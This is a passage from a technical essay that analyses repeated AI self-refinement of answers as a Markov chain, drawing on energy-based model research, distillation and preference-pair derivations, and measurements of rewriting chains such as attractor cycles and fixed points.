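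The likelihood the model assigned to its generated samples was also misleading. In models trained with chains that were too short, it reached the level of the real data at about k steps and kept rising, while every comparison with the data showed the samples getting worse. A refining model that scores its own rewrites could produce the same pattern. If its scores keep rising past those it gives to carefully written reference answers, the developer should check the answers independently before treating the rise as an improvement.

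Many earlier papers showed samples from short chains started at the training data. Decelle and colleagues point out that such samples show only that the data are stable over a few steps. Small edits between successive rounds of refinement are weak evidence of convergence for the same reason.

### Persistent chains and larger models

Persistent chains are a common way to reduce the computation needed for convergence, but they too have to keep up with the changing model. *Spherical Boltzmann machines* (Tulinski, Cocco and colleagues, 2026) calculates how fast the chains must move in a model simple enough to solve. The model's outputs are points on a high-dimensional sphere, and a parameter ν sets how far the persistent chain moves for each change in the weights. Below a critical value of ν, training settles on a biased model, and training for longer does not correct it.

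With slow sampling, the distance from the true distribution drops almost to its ideal value during training, then rises and settles at a higher level. Stopping training early therefore helps when sampling is slow, but not when the chain keeps up with training. The derivation uses methods from statistical physics and is not rigorous, though it agrees with simulations. Tulinski and colleagues found the same qualitative pattern in small restricted Boltzmann machines and in models of protein sequences, but they do not claim that the critical values carry over.

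A much larger image model complicates the rule that samples are best when generated with the number of steps used in training. In *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis*, Lee, Gladstone and Du (2026) trained a 609-million-parameter transformer on ImageNet with 40 steps per update, then varied the number of steps used to generate images. Inception Score is higher when the images are varied and a classifier can recognise them with confidence. Precision measures the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall measures how much of the variety of real images the generated ones cover.

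| Sampling steps | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.63 | 106 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 60 | 3.82 | 176 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 80 | 4.72 | 221 | 0.81 | 0.51 |

The best of these lengths by FID is 60 steps, which is 1.5 times the training length. Precision and Inception Score are still rising at 80 steps, while recall falls throughout. The best stopping point therefore depends on the measure. A developer who counted only recognisable images would keep adding steps as the images became less varied, and the same could happen with refined answers if a judge scores them one at a time.

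This sampler is difficult to compare directly with the earlier experiments for two reasons. First, 99% of its training chains continue from stored samples, so a stored sample has eventually gone through about 100 runs on average, or 4,000 steps, although each run draws a new image class. Second, the sampler adds very little noise. Its step size is 500 and its noise scale is 0.05, while the standard Langevin formula would require a noise scale of about 32. A long run therefore behaves much like gradient descent, and its samples would lose variety even with a perfect energy function. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the sampler is biased, and they add a training term that favors samples that have low energy and differ from one another.

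### Repairs

Other repairs correct the gradient without waiting for convergence. In *Efficient Training of Energy-Based Models Using Jarzynski Equality* (Carbone, Hua and colleagues, 2023), each chain carries a weight e^A that changes as the energy function changes. For any quantity f, the average under the current model is then

E_model[f] = E[f e^A] / E[e^A],

where the averages on the right are over the weighted chains. The formula is exact even if the chains mix slowly, provided that they start with exact samples from the initial model.

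Suppose 1,000 chains are split equally between two regions and can't cross from one to the other, and the model gives each region half of its probability. An update then lowers the energy everywhere in the first region by log 3, which triples that region's probability relative to the other's. The correct split is now 75% to 25%, but the chains are still split equally. Tripling the weights of the 500 chains in the first region gives an estimate of 1,500/(1,500 + 500) = 75% for that region, which is correct even though no chain has moved.

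Carbone and colleagues tested their method on mixtures of Gaussian distributions, on photographs, and on handwritten digits whose proportions they deliberately skewed. It recovered the digit proportions, while contrastive divergence and persistent chains did not. However, a few chains can end up with most of the weight, which leaves too few effective samples.

That difficulty proved serious on data with well-separated clusters. Béreux, Decelle and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Training and Sampling of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, tried the reweighting method on such datasets and found training either too unstable or too slow. They also report that mixing times peak sharply whenever the model learns a new cluster, rather than simply growing during training as the earlier account described. They consider more steps per update a sufficient remedy for ordinary image datasets, but not for strongly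 clustered data such as genomes.

Béreux and colleagues avoid the first peaks by calculating the main directions of variation in the data and building them into the model before ordinary training begins. To sample, they save copies of the model from different stages of training, run a chain on each, and swap states between neighbouring copies. Chains on early copies mix quickly, so a state can cross between clusters there and then return to the final model. This method, called parallel trajectory tempering, mixed much faster than standard alternatives.

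Diffusion recovery likelihood, a 2021 method for images, divides the problem into easier ones by learning the distribution of an image given a noisier version of it. According to *MCMC* (2025), an overview of sampling methods, long sampling runs from these conditional distributions still give realistic images.

Most of these repairs rely on quantities that ordinary refinement lacks, because a refinement prompt defines a kernel but doesn't provide energies or relative probabilities. Reweighting requires the energy of each sample before and after an update, and exchanging states requires the relative probabilities of the states under both models.

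### Running the same tests on refinement

These results do not imply that refined answers are best at the number of rounds a developer chooses. Training an energy-based model changes the kernel until k steps reproduce the data, which creates the peak at k. A refinement prompt and its model stay fixed while the chain runs, and no training process has fitted them to four rounds. The step counts also don't apply to refinement, just as those from the token-by-token chain on BERT don't.

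Developers may still produce a weaker version of the effect when they choose between prompts, because comparing prompts after a fixed number of rounds favours fast kernels over those with better equilibria. Suppose 90% of first drafts are objectionable. Prompt A has the probabilities used earlier, 0.6 for repair and 0.1 for spoiling, while prompt B repairs with probability 0.3 and spoils with probability 0.01. After four rounds, 14.9% of answers are objectionable under A and 22.9% under B, so a developer who compares them then keeps A. But B's limit is 3.2%, compared with 14.3% for A, and B is already ahead by the sixth round.

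The tests carry over more easily, because running a chain for longer or from a different start requires no energy function. In the lecturing example, 23% of answers contain lecturing after four rounds. If the developer ran the chain for 40 rounds, the share would rise to 71%, which would show that the 23% figure depends on when the chain stops.

The two-start check needs a substitute for real data, such as reference answers that people have written to follow the principles. Suppose 5% of the reference answers and 10% of the first drafts contain lecturing, and after four rounds the shares are 19% and 23%. With 200 answers from each start, the standard error of the difference is about four percentage points, so the two starts would appear to agree. But the rise from 5% to 19% among the reference answers is more than four standard errors, which shows that the kernel moves answers away from the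 target.

Researchers who train energy-based models have thousands of real examples to use as references. A developer who has only a list of principles would have to collect reference answers first. Even then, the check could not detect a fault that those answers share with the chain's equilibrium.

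## Analysis: what a model learns from chains stopped early

Training an energy-based model stops when the samples agree with the data on certain averages. The samples are taken after K steps of the chain, so they can agree with the data even if the energy function is badly wrong. This explains how the models in the previous section produced realistic images from a poor energy function. Distillation on refined answers does not adjust the chain to match data in this way. What the model learns depends on whether the developer trains it on the rewrites alone or on pairs of drafts and rewrites.

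### Matching the data with an unfinished chain

Nijkamp and colleagues give the basic argument in the paper that recommends keeping the sampler and discarding the energy. In the simplest case, the energy is a weighted sum of fixed features of the output, U(x; θ) = −Σ θ_i h_i(x), where the h_i might be the responses of a pre-trained image network. The derivative of the energy with respect to each weight is then the corresponding feature with its sign reversed. The training gradient is zero when every feature has the same average over the samples as over the data, a condition known as moment matching.

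If the chains have converged, the equilibrium distribution satisfies this condition. If they have run for only K steps, the K-step distribution satisfies it, and the equilibrium distribution generally does not.

The two-output model from the previous section shows the effect. Output A has energy 0, output B has energy θ, and 30% of the data are B. Suppose that half of the chains start at each output. At every step, a chain redraws its output from the model's distribution with probability 0.2 and otherwise keeps it. If s is the model's equilibrium share of B, the share after K steps is

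s + 0.8^K (0.5 − s).

Training adjusts θ until this equals 0.3.

| Steps in training | Learned θ | Share of B after K steps | Share of B at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.31 | 30% | 9% |
| 4 | 1.65 | 30% | 16% |
| 10 | 0.96 | 30% | 28% |
| Unlimited | 0.85 | 30% | 30% |

With one or two steps there is no solution, because more than 30% of the chains are still at B even if the model gives B zero probability. Nijkamp and colleagues had the same problem with images and added noise to the training data to make the condition easier to satisfy when K is small.

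Moment matching is a limited guarantee because many distributions share the same averages. Of all the distributions that match the data's average features, the converged maximum-likelihood model has the highest entropy, a measure of variety. The paper proves that the K-step distribution's Kullback-Leibler divergence from that model equals the model's entropy minus the K-step distribution's entropy. This is a reason to start short chains from noise that is as varied as possible. In a deep network, the matched features are the derivatives of the energy at the final weights, so training determines which statistics the samples match.

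Nijkamp and colleagues also argue for running as many steps as the developer's compute allows, because a longer run under a fixed energy always brings the samples closer to equilibrium. But retraining with a larger K changes the energy, so the argument does not extend directly to comparisons between separately trained models.

### Equilibrium plus a correction

Agoritsas, Catania and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the effects of non-convergent MCMC in the training of Energy-Based Models*, turn this argument into a theorem about what happens at other chain lengths. They assume that the chain is irreducible and satisfies detailed balance. The distribution after K steps is then

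μ_K = π + Λ(K, μ_0), with Λ(K, μ_0) = Σ_α c_α λ_α^K u_α.

Each u_α is a fixed pattern of deviation from equilibrium that shrinks by a factor λ_α per step, and c_α is the amount of that pattern in the starting distribution. The pattern that shrinks most slowly determines the mixing time. The two-state refinement example has only one pattern, and the correction to the objectionable share is 0.3^K (b_0 − 1/7).

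Substituting μ_K for the model's distribution in the training gradient gives

gradient = E_π[f] − E_data[f] + Σ_x f(x) Λ(x), where f = ∂U/∂θ.

Training therefore ends when the equilibrium average and the correction add up to the data average. In the two-output model with K = 4, the 30% consists of 16.1% from the equilibrium and 13.9% from the correction. Training fits the energy with the correction included, so the energy reproduces the data average only when the same correction is present.

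The theorem states that a model trained to zero gradient reproduces the data's averages if its samples are generated as they were in training, with the same update rule, starting distribution and number of steps. Changing any of these generally makes the model's averages differ from the data's. If the four-step model above runs for ten steps, the share of B falls to 20%. If all chains start at B and run for four steps, the share is 50%.

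A second theorem covers training that stops early. Close enough to the end of training, each average has a sampling length at which its error is zero, and this length moves towards K as training continues. In the four-step example, the error is zero after about 7.2 steps when the equilibrium share of B has fallen to 25%, and after 4.9 steps when it has fallen to 20%. Before the end of training, different averages can have different best lengths.

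### Solvable models and numerical tests

The correction is usually impossible to calculate, but Agoritsas and colleagues found two models in which it has a formula. One is a Gaussian model, whose energy in a single direction is Jx²/2 and whose equilibrium variance is 1/J. If the chains follow Langevin dynamics for a time k and start with variance v_0, their variance is

v_k = v_0 e^(−2Jk) + (1 − e^(−2Jk))/J.

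Training sets this equal to the variance of the data. Suppose the data have variance 4 and every chain starts at zero. With k = 10, training gives J = 0.248 and an equilibrium variance of 4.03, which is nearly correct. With k = 3, the samples still have variance 4, but the equilibrium variance is 6.9. With k of 2 or less, there is no valid solution. Noise alone adds 2 units of variance per unit of time, so a variance of 4 requires an energy that is flat at k = 2 and pushes the chains outwards at smaller k. Neither kind of energy defines a probability distribution.

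With shorter chains, each update takes less compute but training converges more slowly, so total compute is lowest at an intermediate K. If the starting points are correlated across directions, short chains also rotate the directions of variation that the model learns.

The other solvable model is a Boltzmann machine, which has binary units with pairwise connections. Agoritsas and colleagues solved it for weak connections and reached the same conclusions.

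They then tested the predictions on models without a formula. A convolutional energy function trained with 150 steps on small photographs gave its best images after 150 steps. A Boltzmann machine learned from simulated magnets, each a grid of 49 units that point up or down and tend to point the same way as their neighbours. It was trained with five steps, and its error in the pairwise correlations was lowest after five steps.

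The magnets had known connection strengths, so the team could check the learned model as well as its samples. Models trained with one step produced samples as good as those from models trained with 50, provided that each model was sampled with the same number of steps used in its training. This held even for correlations among four units and for a measure of entropy, neither of which appears in the training gradient. The connection strengths learned with two or more steps captured useful information, but those learned with one step were very poor, so good samples were no evidence that the model had learned the rules that produced the data.

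### Training on the final rewrites

In ordinary distillation, a developer trains a new model to assign high probability to the stored answers by minimizing a loss, the average of −log q(y) over those answers, where q is the new model's distribution. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the loss is lowest when q equals the distribution of the stored answers. *Approximate Inference with Amortised MCMC* (Li, Turner and Liu, 2017) uses this loss to train a fast sampler on the outputs of a short Markov chain.

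If the stored answers come from round K, the new model learns μ_K. The refinement kernel stays fixed, so no energy can compensate for the correction. The new model generates answers without running a chain, so a developer doesn't have to match any number of steps at generation time. But the correction Λ(K, μ_0), which depends on the first drafts and the choice of K, becomes part of the new model's behaviour.

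Energy-based training at least forces the K-step distribution to match real data on some averages. Distillation doesn't compare the rewrites with any target, so μ_K has no tendency to match one.

A developer can increase the correction without noticing by training on the answers from every round, as Bai and colleagues did for Constitutional AI. The result is the average of the distributions at rounds 1 to K. In the two-state example:

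| First drafts | Round 4 only | Rounds 1 to 4 together |
|---|---|---|
| 90% objectionable | 14.9% | 22.3% |
| 5% objectionable | 14.2% | 13.3% |
| Difference due to the drafts | 0.7 points | 9.0 points |

Training on all four rounds gives four times as many examples, but the drafts have about 13 times as much influence on the result. The early rounds may still be worth including for their variety. A developer who includes them should estimate the objectionable share from the whole training set, because the share in the last round is much lower.

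### When the new model writes the next drafts

Many developers repeat the process, using the distilled model to write the drafts for the next dataset. If the refining model and prompt stay the same, the draft distribution after n generations is μ_0 P^(nK). Ten generations with one round each therefore have the same effect as one generation with ten rounds, apart from training errors. Repeated distillation approaches the kernel's equilibrium even if each chain is short.

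Li and colleagues use this procedure deliberately, with a kernel built for a known target. The sampler proposes outputs, a few steps of MCMC improve them, and the sampler learns to produce the improved versions. *Cooperative Training of Descriptor and Generator Networks* (2016) uses the name "MCMC teaching" for a similar loop, in which a generator drafts an image, a chain revises it, and the generator learns from the revision. Li and colleagues warn that their procedure is not guaranteed to converge in general, because a real model can only approximate the improved distribution at each generation.

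A recent theorem gives a rate under ideal conditions. Pauline, Tamogashev and colleagues (2026), in *Amortised Inference through One-Step Implicit Sampling*, alternate between running Langevin dynamics for a time h and moving the sampler a fraction η of the way towards the result. For a target whose energy curves upwards everywhere with strength at least λ, they prove that each generation multiplies the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the target by at most

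1 − η(1 − e^(−2λh)).

With λh = 0.1 and η = 1, this factor is 0.82, so ten generations reduce the divergence to at most 14% of its initial value. The theorem gives no rate for language models, because it assumes exact optimisation and its condition on the energy rules out the kind of separate clusters that slow mixing.

In refinement, repeated distillation leads to whatever equilibrium the prompt and the refining model produce. In the lecturing example, 23% of answers lecture after the first generation of four rounds. The share then rises to 34%, 42%, 49% and 55% over the next four generations, while the objectionable share stays near 14%. A developer could attribute the rise to a newer model or different user prompts, although the refinement prompt has been causing it from the start. If the developer replaces the refining model at each generation, the kernel changes too, and the formula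 μ_0 P^(nK) no longer applies.

### Preference pairs

Developers can also use the drafts as negative examples by training on pairs in which a rewrite is the chosen answer and a draft is the rejected one. *Contrastive Divergence Learning is a Time Reversal Adversarial Game* (2020) shows that contrastive divergence trains a classifier to tell whether a Markov chain is running forwards or backwards. The result below adapts that argument to refinement and is a derivation, not a published finding.

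The standard model of preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a reward r and sets the odds that a judge prefers answer a to answer b at exp(r(a) − r(b)) (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Training chooses the rewards that make the recorded preferences most likely. Since the rewrite is always the preferred answer here, the reward model learns to predict which of two texts is the rewrite.

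Suppose first that the developer draws the rewrites and the drafts independently, from separate chains on the same prompt. The probability that a is the rewrite and b the draft is proportional to μ_K(a) μ_0(b), and the probability of the reverse is proportional to μ_K(b) μ_0(a). The odds are therefore

[μ_K(a)/μ_0(a)] / [μ_K(b)/μ_0(b)],

and the ideal reward is r(y) = log[μ_K(y)/μ_0(y)], up to a constant. This reward depends on K. In the two-state example, the odds in favour of an acceptable answer over an objectionable one are (0.63/0.1)/(0.37/0.9) = 15.3 at K = 1 and 51.4 at K = 4.

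Now suppose that the developer pairs each rewrite with its own draft. The probability that the chain started at b and ended at a is μ_0(b) P^K(b, a), so the odds that a is the rewrite are

[μ_0(b) P^K(b, a)] / [μ_0(a) P^K(a, b)].

If the kernel satisfies detailed balance, then π(b) P^K(b, a) = π(a) P^K(a, b) for every K. Substituting this gives

[π(a)/μ_0(a)] / [π(b)/μ_0(b)],

and the ideal reward is r(y) = log[π(y)/μ_0(y)]. K has dropped out, so one round of refinement is enough to determine the ratio of the equilibrium to the drafts. In the two-state example, a single round repairs 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of all drafts and spoils 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of them, which gives odds of 54. Any other number of rounds gives the same odds.

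The difference matters most for features that change slowly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method of training on pairs, fits the same kind of reward without a separate reward model. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives this reward as β log[q(y)/p(y)], where q is the model in training, p is the model before training and β is a positive constant. If p also wrote the drafts, the ideal result is q(y) proportional to μ_0(y) exp(r(y)/β). At β = 1, this is μ_K for independent pairs and π for pairs that share a chain.

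| Pairs | Odds for acceptable over objectionable | Odds for lecturing over plain | Answers that lecture after DPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, K = 1 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 13.5% |
| Independent, K = 4 | 51.4 | 2.7 | 23% |
| Own draft, any K | 54 | 36 | 80% |

One round adds a lecture to 3.6% of drafts and removes one from 0.1%. A developer who read the rewrites would find lectures in 13.5% of them, only slightly more than in the drafts. But among the pairs in which the tone changes, the chosen answer has the lecture 36 times out of 37. Preference training learns from that ratio, and in the ideal case it moves the tone fully to equilibrium. A smaller β moves it past equilibrium. At β = 0.5, the ideal share of lectures is 99.3%, while the objectionable share falls to 0.3%.

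Real training would usually not go this far. In 10,000 pairs, only about 370 would differ in tone, and the model would also learn from other differences between the texts. The direction of the effect is still a good reason to check which features change within pairs, even if they change rarely.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built a dataset with this pairing. An eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answered 32,000 prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo made small improvements to each answer. They compared the result with three other datasets on the same prompts, including one in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answers from scratch. The revised pairs shared 43% of their tokens, compared with 24% for the pairs written from scratch, and produced the best-performing models of the four datasets. The researchers attribute this performance mainly to the close match within each pair, which leaves fewer irrelevant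 differences for the model to learn. They did not compare different numbers of rounds or test for detailed balance, so their results neither support nor contradict the derivation.

### Where the derivation breaks down

The ideal rewards assume that the training data contain each pair of texts in both orders. With long answers this almost never happens, because a chain that turns a rough draft into a polished rewrite will almost never turn the rewrite back into that draft. The reward model therefore has to generalise from features that many texts share. Omer and Michaeli describe what can go wrong in image models. If the two images in a pair differ in smoothness, the classifier can pick out the noisy one by that difference alone, and training nearly stops before the model has learned much about the data. A reward model could similarly recognise rewrites by their length or polish and learn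 little about the principles.

K can also matter again when the reward model ignores relevant differences. In the earlier example with hidden types of fault, a round repairs most blatant faults but few subtle ones. If newly spoiled answers have the same mix of faults as the objectionable drafts, this chain satisfies detailed balance. But a reward model trained only on whether an answer is objectionable would learn odds of 54 from one round and 20 from a very long chain, because one round mostly repairs the blatant faults.

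Without detailed balance, the result can fail even for a reward model that recognises every text. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and each round moves from 1 to 2, 2 to 3 or 3 to 1 with probability 0.6. It moves the opposite way with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves the answer unchanged. At equilibrium, each answer has a share of one third. If 80% of the drafts are answer 1 and 10% are each of the others, the ratio of equilibrium to draft probability is 8 times as high for answers 2 and 3 as for answer 1. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards give different odds:

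| | Answer 2 over answer 1 | Answer 3 over answer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium relative to drafts | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Own-draft pairs, K = 1 | 9.6 | 4.9 |
| Own-draft pairs, K = 2 | 7.8 | 8.2 |

With one round, the fit underrates answer 3, because most chains must pass through answer 2 to reach it. DPO with β = 1 would then produce the three answers in shares of 36%, 43% and 22%. The error is much smaller after two rounds and disappears as the chain mixes, because the rewrite no longer depends on the draft.

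If the drafts were already spread equally over the three answers, the best-fitting rewards would all be equal. They would predict that each answer beats each of the others half the time, although after one round 2 beats 1, 3 beats 2 and 1 beats 3, each by six to one. More generally, *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that if no Bradley-Terry reward reproduces a set of preferences, the best-fitting reward depends on which answers the developer samples for comparison.

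It is unclear how far real refinement departs from detailed balance. Song and colleagues found approximate balance when models moved between single words or formulas, but results on such small tasks may not extend to paragraphs. Refinement could easily produce cycles if, for example, a model tends to add caveats to a short answer, reorganise the longer answer into sections, and then condense it into a short answer again.

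### Does the chain need to converge?

Researchers on energy-based models disagree about whether an unconverged chain is a fault. Nijkamp and colleagues treat the K-step sampler as the product, so they see no need for the energy to be right as well. Agoritsas and colleagues also recommend short runs from random starts for generating samples. A developer of alignment data could similarly argue that people should judge a model trained on the fourth rewrite by its answers, and that the chain's equilibrium is irrelevant because nobody will run the chain that long. In the lecturing example, stopping after four rounds gives better answers than converging.

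The opposing view is that the rule matters more than the samples. Scientists who fit an energy to protein sequences want to learn which parts of the protein interact, and they can't learn this from a sampler with the wrong energy. Agoritsas and colleagues advise caution here because the equilibrium of such a model misdescribes the data. Decelle and colleagues recommend short runs for producing convincing samples quickly and long ones for learning the correct distribution. Even Nijkamp and colleagues end their paper by saying that they ultimately want valid energy functions. In alignment, the written principles play the role of the energy function. A developer who publishes principles may claim that they determine the model's behaviour, but they do not fully explain it if the behaviour also depends on the drafts and the number of rounds.

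The first position is weaker for refinement than for images. In energy-based training, real data correct the K-step sampler at every update. A refinement pipeline has no such correction unless the developer adds one, so judging the short run by its outputs requires a measure of quality that doesn't come from the refining model. The judgement also applies only to one combination of drafting model, prompt and K. For example, if the developer switches from a drafting model that lectures in 10% of its answers to one that lectures in 50%, the share of lectures after four rounds under the same principles rises from 23% to 56%.

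Convergence alone would not satisfy someone who wants the principles to determine the behaviour, because a chain can converge to an equilibrium that violates them. They need separate evidence that the chain has converged and that its equilibrium follows the principles.

Preference training makes it harder to treat a short run's rewrites as the final product, because the new model may not reproduce them at all. A developer could inspect the rewrites from a single round, accept that 13.5% of them lecture, and then train on pairs that push the model towards a rate of 80%. To judge by outputs, the developer would have to test the trained model, because the rewrites would give no warning of this change.

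## Measurements of texts rewritten many times

The long runs that exposed faults in energy-based models are also possible with language models. Several groups have fed a model's output back to it for between ten and 500 rounds and recorded how the text changed. They usually asked the model to polish, paraphrase or translate, without a critique or written principles, so the step counts below come from tasks related to alignment refinement and may not apply to it.

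### Texts that stop changing

In the experiment closest to ordinary refinement, Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 repeatedly polish 50 machine learning abstracts, and the chains settled quickly. They measured each round's change as the edit distance between successive versions (the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the next) divided by the length of the longer version. They ran every abstract at the model's default temperature and again at temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most likely next token.

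| | Default temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Chains with at least one unchanged round | 94% | 100% |
| Average rounds to the first unchanged text | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Average rounds to approximate convergence | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Average change in the tenth round | 0.55% | 0.03% |
| Chains unchanged in the tenth round | 56% | 92% |

At temperature 0, all 50 chains had a round that left the text unchanged, yet four changed again in the tenth round. A fully deterministic model that returned a text unchanged once would do so in every later round, so some randomness must remain in the service. One unchanged round therefore does not establish that a text has reached a fixed point, even at temperature 0.

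At the default temperature, the average change in round t + 1 closely followed the curve 0.0585 e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070. The part of the change above a floor of 0.7% shrank each round to about 40% of its previous value. Wu and colleagues suggest using this levelling-off as a stopping rule, ending refinement once the edits stay below a small threshold, such as the 2% in their definition of approximate convergence.

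The changes in the same curve add up to only about 17% of the text over ten rounds, so the average final abstract can differ from the original by roughly that much at most. If two people had written abstracts of the same paper that differed by 70%, and the chains starting from them both followed this curve, the two versions would still differ by at least 36% after ten rounds, although each chain would have passed the stopping rule.

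A chain whose stopping point is determined by its starting text is trapped rather than mixed. A stopping rule based on edit distance first stops the chains that change least. The prompt in this experiment encouraged small edits, because its instructions were to keep any sentence that was already optimal and to avoid needless paraphrase. The rule can also stop a chain that is still drifting. Edits of 1.5% per round fall below the 2% threshold, but 50 such rounds in a consistent direction could replace most of a text.

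To check whether the settled texts were good, Wu and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compare three versions of ten abstracts from the temperature 0 runs. It scored them from 1 to 5:

| | Original | After round 1 | After round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 4.0 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Conciseness | 3.9 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Scientific style | 3.5 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| Technical fidelity | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
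| Unnecessary change (lower is better) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The judge preferred the tenth version every time. Since these chains first returned a text unchanged after 2.6 rounds on average, most of the gain after round 1 probably came from the next round or two. The evidence is weak because it comes from ten abstracts and one automated judge, and a language model may favor the style that another language model converges on.

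### Cycles of two rounds

A model told to paraphrase a text can't comply by returning it unchanged. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase English sentences for 15 rounds and found that each version was more similar to the one from two rounds earlier than to the one just before it. In one example, GPT-4o-mini kept swapping "safeguard" and "protection", along with a few other synonyms, in a sentence about the filibuster.

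They measured this with a periodicity score. If T_i is the text after round i, M is the number of rounds and d is the edit distance, the score is

τ = 1 − [1/(M − 2)] Σ_(i=3..M) d(T_i, T_(i−2)).

A perfect two-round cycle scores 1. The table gives their values for six models on English sentences, and for five tasks on longer paragraphs.

| Model | τ | Task | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.86 | Translation there and back | 0.87 |
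| GPT-4o-mini | 0.83 | Polishing | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | Clarifying | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.72 | Paraphrasing | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.71 | Informal to formal style | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.60 | | |

For comparison, Wang and colleagues report an edit distance of 0.68 for a direct paraphrase, which corresponds to a τ of 0.32. But a text that never changes also has a τ of 1, and by the fitted curve above, the polished abstracts would score at least 0.98 without any cycle. Wang and colleagues' comparison of every round with every other is better evidence for cycles, because even rounds resemble each other, as do odd rounds.

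They explain the cycles by noting that a paraphrase can be undone, since the original sentence is a valid paraphrase of its paraphrase. Over the rounds, each text became easier to predict from the one before it, and the earlier text became about as easy to predict from the later one. When they showed the model the previous version as well as the current one and asked for something different from both, the cycle lengthened to three rounds.

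The cycles were hard to break. Picking one of four prompts at random each round did not remove them, and neither did alternating among four models. Higher temperatures made the texts differ more, but the two-round pattern lasted until the output became nonsense. A more elaborate prompt that demanded varied grammar lowered τ from 0.80 to 0.67. When Wang and colleagues altered 5% of the text after each round, replacing words with synonyms lowered τ only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62.

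At each round, the model produced ten candidates and the team kept the most probable one, which strengthens the cycles. Suppose the most probable paraphrase of a text has probability 0.3. A single sample produces it 30% of the time, but at least one of ten independent samples produces it with probability 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%. A return trip made of two such steps has probability 9% with single samples and 94% with this selection. Because selection is part of the kernel, a pipeline that draws one sample per round should show weaker cycles. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that choosing among the candidates at random reduced the periodicity with little loss of meaning.

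Cycles can still occur with single samples. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked models to modify short programs that steer an agent around a grid, in chains of 300 modification steps at a temperature of 1. One chain spent most of its run switching between two programs. Of 150 chains from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, 71% contained fewer than 100 distinct programs, whereas chains from a conventional method that replaces random parts of a program contained about 270.

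The wording of the prompt had a large and unpredictable effect on the number of distinct programs. Over 30 runs each, a request for "exploratory modifications" produced 269 on average, and a request for "minor but meaningful modifications" produced 52. Some prompts that looked alike to Gurkan and colleagues gave very different results. The model also mattered. Under the same four prompts, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning as many as 301, although the team ran each of these combinations only once.

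### Why consecutive drafts mislead

Suppose a chain alternates between two versions of a text that differ by 30%. A rule that compares each draft with the previous one measures a 30% change in every round and never stops the chain. The developer may conclude that the chain needs more rounds, although more rounds would only repeat the same two versions. Comparing drafts two rounds apart shows no change, but the stored answer still depends on whether the number of rounds, K, is even or odd.

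A cycle can also spoil a comparison between starts. Two chains may reach the same cycle out of step, so that one is at A whenever the other is at B. Their lengths then differ by 20 words at every round, but over any two successive rounds both average 110. The developer needs both gaps between drafts, and several starts, to tell the main cases apart:

| Behaviour | Change from last draft | Change from two drafts ago | Do different starts agree? |
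|---|---|---|---|
| Trapped near the start | None | None | No |
| One fixed point for all starts | None | None | Yes |
| One two-round cycle for all starts | Large | None | After pooling two rounds |
| Equilibrium with varied texts | Large | Large | Yes, in distribution |
| Slow drift | Small | Up to twice as large | Not yet |

The cases in the first two rows look identical when only a single chain is examined. In the fourth row, the chain has mixed and further rounds are useless, but a stopping rule based on edit distance would keep it running indefinitely.

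### Chains that keep producing new text

With sampling, many chains of rewrites keep producing new text until the experiment ends. Geng and colleagues took the first sentences of 450 book summaries, film scripts and news articles and had four models rephrase each for 50 rounds. The chains typically reached a fixed point or a short cycle within a few rounds under greedy decoding, but produced many more distinct sentences under sampling at temperature 0.7.

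Two small models rewrote the same short sentence differently. Starting from "We begin with a prologue", the Qwen model from the earlier example was still moving between the same two sentences at round 50, even with sampling. With the same prompt and decoding settings, a Llama model had expanded the sentence to 24 words by round 10 and 36 by round 50. It had added background information, a setting and a solid foundation for later events, although the prompt asked it to preserve the meaning.

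Geng and colleagues then ran GPT-4o-mini for 500 rounds from the same 450 sentences:

| | Film scripts | Book summaries | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct sentences in the first 50 rounds | 24 | 24 | 31 |
| Distinct sentences in all 500 rounds | 104 | 106 | 163 |
| Chains with at most three sentences in the last 50 rounds | 7% | 11% | 5% |
| Chains with a new sentence in the last 50 rounds | 67% | 66% | 76% |

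Geng and colleagues also estimated a transition kernel from the first half of each chain, treating each frequently visited sentence as a state and pooling the rest. The kernel's stationary distribution predicted the second half less well (median total variation distances of 0.31 to 0.41) than the raw frequencies from the first half did (0.25 to 0.33). They conclude that the chains had not settled into a stationary regime after 500 rounds.

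That is plausible, but these measurements don't prove it. A chain at equilibrium over millions of possible sentences would also keep producing new ones. Two halves of 250 rounds also differ by chance. Even independent draws from a dozen equally likely states would give a distance of about 0.12, and successive rounds of a chain contain less information than those would. Starting several chains from different paraphrases of the same sentence would have been a more direct test.

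When GPT-4o-mini rephrased 450 paragraphs for 50 rounds, whole paragraphs seldom repeated word for word, but single sentences did. The sentence "Hooray for best friends!" appeared in all 50 rounds. On average, each sentence in the original paragraph produced 20 to 27 distinct sentences. Alignment answers are usually at least a paragraph long, so a test that stops only at an exact repeat could keep running long after a chain's important features have settled.

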